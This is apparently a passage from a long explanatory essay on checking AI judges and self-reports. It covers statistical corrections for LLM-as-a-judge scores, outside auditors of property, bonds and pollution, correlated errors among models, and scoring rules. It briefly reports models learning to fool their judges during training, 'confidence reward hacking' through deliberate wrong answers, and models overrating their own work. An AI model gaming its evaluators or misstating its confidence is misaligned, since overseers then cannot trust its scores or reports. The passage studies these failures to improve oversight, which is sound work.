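The usual error bars around a raw pass rate are misleading. If a judge grades 10,000 outputs and passes 80 percent, the standard 95 percent margin is less than one point either way, which is very precise but centred on the wrong number. In an experiment by Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, none of the usual 95 percent intervals from 50 repeated runs contained the true value. After correction, about 95 percent of intervals did. (The "true" scores came from GPT-5, and the judge was a much cheaper model, so the experiment tested the statistics rather than agreement with people.)

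The error bars on a corrected score have to include the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a margin of about 7 points around 73 percent and about 14 points around 57 percent. The second margin is wider because the more lenient judge has a *J* of only 0.35, and dividing by *J* magnifies the sampling errors as well as the result.

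Someone with 200 gold labels for a random sample of outputs could ignore the judge and count the good ones, with a margin of error of 6 or 7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction does better than this only when the judge is accurate enough. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right more than about 85 percent of the time, even in the most favourable case. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

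Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the labels. It starts with the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and adds the average difference between the gold label and the verdict in a random sample. Suppose the judge passes 80 percent overall. In a sample of 200, it passes 162 outputs, or 81 percent, but only 147, or 73.5 percent, are good. The difference is −7.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 72.5 percent.

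The margin is smaller because the judge's average error is often easier to pin down than the average quality. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = good share in the sample + λ × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's grades. PPI++ sets λ to the value that gives the smallest margin, which is about 0.68 for the first judge and 0.54 for the lenient one. The table compares the methods, assuming 200 gold labels and an unlimited number of outputs that only the judge has graded.

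| Method | Margin when 73% are good | Margin when 57% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | ±6.2 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±7.4 points | ±13.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points | ±6.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points | ±6.2 points |

The judge helps moderately. Without it, a margin of 4.9 points would take about 320 gold labels instead of 200. The lenient judge saves only about 45 labels.

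More recent methods improve on this mainly by using more of the information in the judge's output. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents a method about as precise as PPI++ for pass-or-fail verdicts. Landesberg and Narayan use the judge's full score instead of reducing it to pass or fail, and they use the labelled sample to estimate the true score expected for each combination of judge score and answer length. On one set of human preferences, their intervals were about one-ninth as wide as those from the Rogan–Gladen correction.

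All of these methods estimate averages. For a single score, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction. In the simplest version, the user measures the gap between the judge's score and the human score on each labelled example, then finds the size that 90 percent of the gaps don't exceed. If that is 1.5 points, a new score of seven becomes a range from 5.5 to 8.5. About 90 percent of such ranges should contain the human score if the new outputs resemble the labelled ones.

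There also have to be enough labels, and they must be separate from any used to improve the judge. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected results were below zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers adjusted until it agreed with people on 80 percent of a small sample, but it agreed with them on only 51.9 percent of the full set.

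### When a correction goes out of date

A correction can fail when the share of good outputs changes. Suppose the first judge moves to harder work, where 40 percent of outputs are good, and its error rates stay the same. It will pass 62 percent of all outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true 40 percent, but prediction-powered inference with the old labels still subtracts about 7 points and gives 55 percent. Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this weakness in their own method, which was off by about 14 points when the labelled sample had the wrong mix, while the Rogan–Gladen correction was off by less than one.

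But the Rogan–Gladen correction depends on the judge making the same errors on everyone's work. Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of its own outputs when 57 percent are good, and 76 percent of a rival's when 65 percent are good. Someone who assumes that it passes 40 percent of bad outputs in both cases will get corrected figures of 73 and 65 percent. The judge's model is actually eight points behind the rival. The raw pass rates put it four points ahead, and the correction increases that lead to eight.

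*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points (95 percent interval 19 to 49). A second judge, from the Gemma family, made the same mistake, so favouritism towards a related model can't be the cause. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen.

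PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points, which is too much. Fiedler therefore recommends that anyone comparing models report the judge's error rates for each model and make weaker claims if the rates differ or *J* is low. Using a judge then saves less work, because each new model needs its own labels.

Researchers don't always have the labels they need to check a judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to count how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The labelled sample contained no pairs of human reviewers, so the researchers assumed that the judge's error rates for those pairs were the same as for the pairs in the sample. They call this assumption plausible but untested. If it is wrong, the corrected figure could change a lot when similar pairs are rare. For example,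 if the judge marks 10 percent of pairs as similar, the corrected figure is about 8 percent when the judge wrongly marks 3 percent of dissimilar pairs as similar, and less than 4 percent when it wrongly marks 7 percent.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing a correction before reusing it, by collecting 50 to 200 new labels for each model or period and checking whether the corrected scores are right on average. GPT-4o-mini failed this test when it judged its own computer code, because its corrected scores were still 6.5 points too high. They advise, "Never judge a model with itself without auditing transport", meaning without checking that the correction carries over. A pass is less informative than a failure, because with 100 labels the first judge's average error would have a margin of about 7 points, and the test could easily miss a smaller shift.

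A correction is most likely to become obsolete when the model is trained on the judge's scores, because the model can learn to write bad answers that the judge passes. Rentschler and Roberts saw this happen. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a small judge's scores rose sharply while the model's accuracy peaked early.

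Subtracting the known bias from every reward wouldn't prevent this, for much the same reason that investors' discounts don't stop managers in Stein's model. Each reward would be as far from the group's average as before, so answers that fool the judge would still have an advantage.

Suppose after such training only half of the model's outputs are good, and the judge passes 95 percent of good ones and 90 percent of bad ones. Its pass rate is 92.5 percent, from which the old correction estimates that 95 percent of outputs are good. New labels would reveal the problem, but they wouldn't make the correction usable, because *J* has fallen to 0.05. Even with 200 new labels, the Rogan–Gladen margin would be about 73 points either way. Counting the good outputs in a random sample of 200 would give a margin of 7 points.

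## Which outside checks work, and when does independence fail?

Even counting the good outputs in a sample requires someone who can recognise them. A check is independent when the assessor's errors and rewards are not tied to the producer's. Outsiders don't always meet this condition, since a valuer may need the client's business next year, and a model from another developer may have learned the same false claim.

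### What outside valuers add

When a commercial building sells, the price gives some idea of how accurate its valuation was. In *The reliability of investment property fair value estimates*, Dietrich, Harris and Muller (2000) studied British companies that had to report the fair value of their investment property every year. The valuations tended to be lower than the eventual selling prices, but much closer to them than the buildings' original cost was. Managers still used their discretion, for example by raising valuations before they borrowed. The valuations were more reliable when external appraisers and the largest audit firms were involved, although well-run companies may be more likely to hire both.

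*Valuation accuracy of external and internal property valuations in Germany* (Reinert, 2021) compares in-house and external valuations using data on 4,805 commercial properties from 1995 to 2013. For buildings that had sold, Reinert adjusted the valuation for market movements and compared it with the sale price. Most valuations of both kinds were within 15 percent of the sale price, but the external ones were significantly closer on average.

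Owners don't choose at random which buildings to sell. If they sell mainly when a buyer offers more than the valuation, the sales will make valuers look too cautious. Reinert therefore also used real sales to estimate what the unsold buildings would have fetched, correcting statistically for differences between sold and unsold buildings. The external valuations were again closer to these prices on average.

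Most in-house valuations also met the 15 percent standard, but that standard is loose. It allows an error of 1.5 million in either direction on a building worth 10 million, so a manager who wants a slightly higher figure can report one and still meet the standard.

Even an outsider with a conflict of interest can add information. When a listed American company receives a takeover offer, its directors have to consider an outside valuation before they accept. Critics say the investment banks that write these valuations just justify the agreed price. Shaffer (2024) found that the valuations can contain valid information about the company's value that its earlier share price did not reflect, such as the expected benefits of combining the two businesses.

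### When the producer picks the checker

A company can get a biased valuation from honest valuers by choosing among them. Suppose five pricing services value the same bond, and each is right on average, with unrelated errors of typically 2 percent. An insurer that always uses the highest figure will overstate the bond's value by about 2.3 percent on average. An AI developer that tries five judges and reports the most favourable score inflates its result in the same way.

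Koo, Sivaramakrishnan and Zhao (2023), in *Third-Party Source Switches*, investigated whether American life insurers change pricing services to replace a poor one or to get a higher price. An earlier version, *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?*, reports that insurers changed the source for 12.4 percent of their securities from 2014 to 2017. They were less likely to correct values that were too high than values that were too low. If they had only wanted accuracy, they should have been equally likely to correct both.

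CUHK Business School's *How insurers inflate bond values to mask underperformance* reports that both motives were present, but shopping for higher values was more common. This shopping was more widespread among financially weak insurers and for rarely traded bonds. Insurers also tended to switch whole groups of securities at once, which made the changes harder to notice. Values got worse when insurers switched to one of the five largest pricing services, and worse still when they switched to a smaller one.

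Auditors seem to have noticed some of this. In the earlier version of the study, they charged higher fees to insurers that had switched to a higher price for securities already valued at or above the consensus, but not when the switch raised a value that had been too low. A higher fee may pay for more careful checking, but it doesn't stop the insurer from choosing the price.

South Korea removed some of the choice in how securities are valued. *Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting* reports that the government set up three bond pricing agencies after the Asian financial crisis, which provide daily values for every security that trades outside an exchange.

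A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat went further. Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions during three visits a year and reported to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, although auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. The fee was typically about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a full set of measurements at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

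Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
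- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 73 percent of these factories had readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, at 75 to 100 percent of the legal limit. The colleges found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit, compared with 7 percent above it in the auditors' reports. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by about 80 percent.

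Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so better auditors weren't the reason for the difference. Factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

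Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from their experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but other things could have changed that year. The changes also support each other. Repeat visits alone would leave factories free to choose lenient auditors, and random assignment alone would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring anything. Even the full package didn't end false reporting, since auditors still recorded 39 percent of factories as just within the particulate limit, while the colleges found 14 percent there.

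The auditors under the old system were outsiders with the right qualifications and equipment. The main problem was that they had little reason to use their skills. The better arrangement cost nearly twice as much per audit, plus the cost of repeat visits, but it required repeating only a fifth of the original readings.

### When the checker has nothing to compare with

The engineering colleges could measure the same chimney again. A regulator who doubts an insurer's valuation of a bond usually compares it with the values other insurers report, which is possible only if they also own the bond.

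Sen and Sharma tested whether closer supervision was linked to less inflated bond values at insurers in 2008. Each American state supervises the insurers based there. The average state had about one financial examiner for every four insurers, while the best-staffed states had at least one for every two and the worst had fewer than one for every ten. In states with more examiners, larger budgets or more unscheduled inspections, insurers inflated the values of their bonds less, but only for bonds that several insurers in the state owned. For bonds with a single owner, more supervision made no detectable difference.

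The comparison covers only 43 states, so it could have missed a real effect on single-owner bonds. States that spend more on supervision may also attract more careful insurers, but if that were the whole explanation, one would expect those insurers' single-owner bonds to be less inflated too.

This gap in supervision covered a large share of the market, since more than 46 percent of the corporate bonds in the data had only one insurer as an owner. Bonds with one or two owners also traded much less, about seven times a month compared with 64 for the others, so regulators had fewer market prices to use instead. Insurers' values were most inflated for the bonds that were hardest to compare. The gap in credit spreads between insurers' own models and outside prices averaged 2.2 percentage points, but 3.9 points for bonds that companies had sold privately to a few investors.

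After a 2008 rule change let insurers bypass a central valuation office run by the state regulators' association, those that relied most on internal models also increased their holdings of hard-to-value bonds by nearly 2 percent of their total assets, relative to the lightest users of such models. They may have had other reasons to buy these bonds, such as higher interest. Either way, supervisors who checked only the comparable bonds would have missed a growing share of the problem.

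A model could shift in a similar way during training. If an AI research assistant is scored higher for sweeping claims that nobody can check than for specific claims that turn out to be wrong, training will encourage the sweeping ones. The error rate among checkable claims could then fall while its reports became less reliable.

Auditors' expertise helps most when the warning sign is attached to the item under review. Hogan and colleagues found that when there was a simple warning sign, such as a price the insurer had set itself, property and casualty insurers with more expert auditors reported bond values closer to the consensus. Expertise made no such difference when auditors had to connect different parts of the accounts, for example by recognizing that an insurer that had underestimated its future claims might also be overvaluing its bonds. Among insurers that had underestimated claims,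 errors in bond values were larger at those whose auditors were local specialists. These auditors may have noticed the problem with the claims and spent their time on that instead of the bonds.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker that is honest, free to criticise and well supplied with evidence can still miss an error because it would have made the same one. If 20 percent of a model's outputs are defective and a reviewer misses 15 percent of those, then 3 percent of all outputs (0.20 × 0.15) have defects that go undetected.

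Now suppose that half of the defects lie in a blind spot that the reviewer shares with the model. The reviewer misses all of these and 15 percent of the rest:

0.10 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.115

So 11.5 percent of outputs are now undetected defects, almost four times as many. A second reviewer with the same blind spot can catch only defects outside it:

0.10 + 0.10 × 0.15² ≈ 0.102

| Reviewers | Undetected defects, no blind spot | Undetected defects, half in a shared blind spot |
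|---|---|---|
| One | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Two with the same blind spot, if there is one | 0.45% | 10.2% |
| One of these and a weaker outsider | 1.2% | 4.6% |

The outsider in the last row misses 40 percent of defects of every kind. It is a worse second reviewer than another copy of the first reviewer if the first reviewer has no blind spot. But if the first reviewer has one, adding the outsider cuts undetected defects by more than half, while adding the copy barely reduces them.

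The user may not know about the blind spot. If the user tests the reviewer only on defects outside the blind spot, the reviewer will appear to miss 15 percent of defects, but it misses 57.5 percent of the defects that this model produces. Checking with a second copy of the reviewer won't reveal the problem, because the two copies will agree.

Real models have less sharply defined blind spots, but their errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

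Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

Some of this overlap comes from the exam questions rather than the models. One wrong option may be more tempting than the others to anyone, including people. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case two models that give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5 percent of the questions in this exam set contained errors. These errors matter most for the best models, which make few real mistakes, so the false ones are a larger share of their total.

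Kim and colleagues also showed how shared errors distort a judge's marks. Suppose a judge decides whether answers are right by comparing them with its own. The judge is right on 80 percent of questions and the model on 60 percent. They are both right on 55 percent and both wrong on 15 percent. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, the judge gives the model:

55 + 0.60 × 15 = 64 percent

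If wrong answers were random, the overlap would be a third, and the model would score 55 + 5 = 60 percent, its true accuracy. The judge also can't recognise a model better than itself, because it marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right. The measure they started from is:

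similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent of questions. If they agree on 91 percent instead, their similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, which is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5 percent of questions instead of 1 percent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities the models gave to each option.

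Nine AI judges then marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from a larger Llama model, though the Qwen model had scored 41 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51 percent. Some of the judges' apparent preference for models from their own family may therefore come from shared mistakes rather than shared style.

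Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. They found that harder questions explained little of this. If the trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent just as people find it harder to check the work themselves. But the study tested models from 2024 or earlier on exam questions, and errors in the answer key could again explain part of the trend.

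### How many opinions a panel contains

A common remedy is to take a majority vote among several models from different families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

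If the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, a panel of *n* judges is worth:

effective votes = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The expression in brackets also determined how errors add up across a fund's buildings. With nine judges and a correlation ρ of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

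The panel of judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the judges' errors had been unrelated apart from the effect of item difficulty, the panel would have reached about 94 percent. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by their accuracy recovered very little of the loss. Asking them to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

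Using judges from different developers didn't provide much independence. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39 for judges from different families and about 0.44 for judges from the same family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from rival companies, had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 judges to check labels for online shopping, found a larger difference between error correlations within families (0.53) and across them (0.34), probably in part because some judges differed only in their instructions. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it did better than any single judge. This is partly compatible with Kohli's results, because voting helps when judges are about equally good, but weaker judges can outvote a clearly better one. Users also may not know in advance which judge is best,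 and Kohli could identify it only by using the correct answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but this is very little evidence that the group knew the answers, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time.

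A panel is more useful for finding doubtful cases. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 91 percent of the 319 items where all nine judges agreed and on only 63 percent of the other 681. A user could send every disputed item to a person, but that would leave 29 wrong answers that the whole panel had accepted, and the person would have to read more than two-thirds of the material.

### People, tests and proofs

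The main alternatives to a panel of models are people, tests that run the work, and programs that check mathematical proofs.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-family panel | Whether a verdict depends on one model's quirks | Whether the models share a misconception |
| Human review | Whether the work meets a need, including one that nobody wrote down | Whether work is sound if the reviewer lacks the time or skill to follow it |
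| Executable tests | Whether a program gives the expected result in the cases tried | Whether it works in other cases, or whether the expected results are right |
| Proof checker | Whether a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |

Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth about four to six independent votes on the sentence tasks, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The estimate is generous to people because it draws each vote at random from the hundred labels, which ignores any tendency for particular people to make the same mistakes. It also treats the majority's answer as correct, so a misconception shared by most of those people would have counted as the truth.

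People working separately can still make the same mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification and ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. Still, people and models learn in different ways, so a person is likely to catch some errors that every model misses.

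Inattention is often a bigger problem. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, although they could presumably have recognised many of the others by looking carefully. Experience in Gujarat suggests giving reviewers fewer items, paying for the time a proper review takes, and having someone else repeat a random sample. A reviewer who asks a model whether the work is correct may also miss the errors that the model misses.

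Executable tests don't depend on a reviewer's attention or on how convincing the code looks, and a computer can run thousands of them. But someone has to choose the cases and the expected results. In 2023, Liu and colleagues added about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems. Models' measured success rates fell by as much as 29 percent because some code that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

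When a model writes tests for its own program, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Suppose it treats every year divisible by four as a leap year and tests its calendar program on 2023, 2024 and 2100. The program passes all three tests because the model also wrote the test for 2100 to expect a leap year, which is wrong. The tests show only that the program follows the model's rule. Checking the results against a published calendar would reveal the error.

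Tests are also weak at checking what a program must never do. A web page can show every customer in the test the right account and still let an attacker read someone else's. The insecure patches in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues were a problem of this kind.

A proof checker covers every case a claim applies to. The author states the claim in a formal language such as Lean and supplies a proof, and the checker accepts it only if each step follows from the assumptions under fixed rules. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how persuasive it is or whether its author had something to gain. The checker rejects many errors that a lenient judge might pass, such as a missing case or a step that doesn't follow. The checker itself could have a flaw, but the part that has to be right can be fairly small, and people can write a second checker to compare results.

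The remaining weakness is that the formal statement may not match what someone wants. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a model has to prove that a payment program never lets a customer overdraw an account, and represents the balance as a natural number. It can prove that the balance never falls below zero, because no natural number does. The proof is valid even though a customer with three dollars can still spend five.

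If a proof about a program is valid but proves the wrong statement, a second proof checker would accept it too. Someone who knows what the program is for has to read the statement. That is a better use of their attention than checking the proof line by line, because the statement is usually much shorter.

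## Can a self-report be made honest by design?

Outside checks take time and expertise, so it would help if producers had a reason to report accurately. For that, an accurate report has to be worth more to the producer than any other. Removing the reward for a flattering report isn't enough, since the models that Africa and Ting trained overrated their summaries even when the grades earned them no reward. Economists, regulators and AI developers have all tried to make accurate reports worth more, and their designs differ mainly in who finds out the truth and when.

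### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model has to state its confidence in an answer that has a 70 percent chance of being right. Penalizing it by the gap between its stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, encourages exaggeration. If it states 70 percent, the penalty is 0.3 when the answer is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, or 0.42 on average. If it states 100 percent, the penalty is 0 or 1, which averages 0.30.

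Squaring the gap solves the problem. If the true chance is *p* and the model states *q*, then:

average penalty = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first term is smallest when *q* equals *p*. In the example, the average penalty is now 0.21 for stating 70 percent, 0.25 for 90 percent and 0.30 for 100 percent. This penalty is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. A scoring rule is proper if, like this one, it gives the best average score for stating the true probability.

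A weather forecaster can't change the weather, but a model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Under the Brier score alone, it could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0 percent and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added a point for a correct answer:

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. A model that states its true chance *p* of being correct scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average. That is 0.49 for the answer with a 70 percent chance and 0 for a deliberate mistake, so the model does best by giving its best answer and stating its true confidence.

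If the squared penalty counts twice as much as the reward for correctness, an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, on average, and a deliberate mistake scores better. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. Their experiments show that it can happen on practical sets of questions when the reward allows it.

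They also connect these rewards to a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75 percent. A model that states a confidence of *q* in effect answers in every such quiz with a threshold *t* below *q* and declines in the rest. If it overstates its confidence, it answers in some quizzes where it should expect to lose points, and if it understates its confidence, it declines in some where it should expect to gain them. Adding up the scores from all the quizzes, each weighted by 2(1 − *t*), gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

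The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For many of the questions, they had removed some of the necessary paragraphs. The table compares their reward with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, with answers grouped by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, six other question sets | AUROC, six other question sets |
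|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty made the model's confidence far more useful, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the kind of question used in training, though, a separate model that had learned from past results did nearly as well. The self-report had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar questions, but its calibration error was seven times as large there as on familiar ones.

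Later work has varied the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a version for choosing among fixed options. The model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. It earns 1 minus that option's probability if the choice is right, and loses the probability if it is wrong. When the model picks an option it rated at 90 percent, it gains 0.1 or loses 0.9, so it breaks even if such choices are right nine times out of ten. On average, this reward moves the model towards a better Brier score.

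This works only if nothing else depends on the stated number. If the people who rate a model's answers like confidence, and training adds 0.2*q* to the reward, the model does best by stating *p* + 0.1. Like the manager's formula, this reward combines a stake in the report with a penalty for misreporting. A heavier penalty would shrink the exaggeration, but it could also reward deliberate mistakes.

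Scoring also requires a known right answer. In training, a program compares each answer with an answer key almost immediately. When people use the model, there may be no key and no penalty, so they rely on a habit the model learned from questions with known answers.

### Selling at the declared value

A tax can give owners a reason to be honest about what an asset is worth, even if nobody else learns its true value. In *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, Posner and Weyl (2016) propose that owners regularly declare a value for their property, pay tax on that value, and sell to anyone who offers it. They call this a Harberger tax, after the economist Arnold Harberger, who suggested taxing self-assessed values in 1965. An owner who declares too little saves tax but may have to sell the property for less than it is worth, while one who declares too much deters buyers but pays more tax.

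Suppose an owner would be equally happy with her house or $500,000, and the tax is 2 percent a year. The table shows what each declaration costs her in an average year. The cost is the tax, plus any expected loss or minus any expected gain from a forced sale. The chance of a sale is in brackets.

| Declared value | Few buyers | Some buyers | Many buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | $9,200 (0.4%) | $11,000 (4%) | $19,000 (20%) |
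| $500,000 | $10,000 (0.2%) | $10,000 (2%) | $10,000 (10%) |
| $550,000 | $10,950 (0.1%) | $10,500 (1%) | $8,500 (5%) |

The owner does best by declaring her true value only in the middle column, where the chance that someone would pay $500,000 equals the tax rate. Each extra dollar she declares costs her two cents in tax and brings in a dollar if the house sells. At her true value she is indifferent to selling, so only these two effects matter, and they balance when the chance of a sale is 2 percent. She gains by understating the value if there are fewer buyers and by overstating it if there are more.

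Posner and Weyl would not set the tax rate solely to encourage honest valuations, because the tax also discourages improvements. If the owner adds a kitchen that makes the house worth $50,000 more to her, she has to pay another $1,000 a year or risk losing the house for less than it is worth to her. A reviewer for the Cato Institute raises a more basic objection, calling the proposal "horrific" because it could force people to sell their homes. Owners attached to a home can protect it by declaring a higher value, but then they pay tax on the extra amount.

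Taiwan tried something similar with land. According to Taiwan Today, Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Republic of China, wanted landowners to declare the value of their own land and the government to be able to buy it at that value. *Policies and Mechanisms on Land Value Capture* (Lam and Tsui, 1998) lists this option to buy as one of the four parts of a 1954 law on urban land. But *Urban Land Reform* (Taiwan Review, 1964) reports that "technical difficulties" had prevented the government from using it.

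An amendment in 1964 let the government either buy land at its declared value or tax it at its assessed value when the declaration was at least 20 percent below the official assessment. That summer, 64.44 percent of declared values were exactly 80 percent of the assessment, and another 34.55 percent matched it. The law could have revealed what owners knew about their land, but nearly all the declarations just reflected the official figures.

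*Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* (Chang, 2012) studied the Taiwanese system from 1954 to 1977 and found that most landowners declared less than the market value. They did so mainly because the chance of a compulsory purchase was much lower than the tax rate, as in the left-hand column of the table. Taiwan has since moved further from self-assessment. According to *Land Value Tax*, a guide for taxpayers, declared values must now be between 80 and 120 percent of an official value, and if an owner declares nothing, the value is set at 80 percent of the official one.

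The tax therefore depends on willing buyers, who take the place of the outside verdict. They can act at any time, but they need money and enough information to recognise a bargain. Those conditions are hardest to meet for Level 3 assets. For example, a buyer who can't inspect a company's loans won't know whether their declared value is too low.

Managers also usually want to report high values, and a forced sale at an inflated price wouldn't hurt them. To deter exaggeration, the tax would have to cost more than the exaggeration earned, or a rule could require the company to buy the asset from investors at the declared value. A developer could offer something similar for an AI model by paying customers when a confident answer was wrong, but only customers who noticed the mistake would file a claim.

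### Penalising misses later

Banks estimate the risk of their own trading, and the estimate helps determine how much capital they need. The usual measure is value at risk. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of 10 million at the 99 percent level, it should lose more than 10 million on only about one trading day in a hundred. Bank supervisors call a day with a loss above the reported figure an exception.

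The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out a way to check these estimates in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). Supervisors count a bank's exceptions over the past year, and too many exceptions raise the multiplier that turns the risk estimate into a capital requirement. Under the original rules, the multiplier rose from 3 to as much as 4. The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, applies lower multipliers to a different measure of risk but still counts exceptions to value at risk:

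| Exceptions in 250 trading days | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
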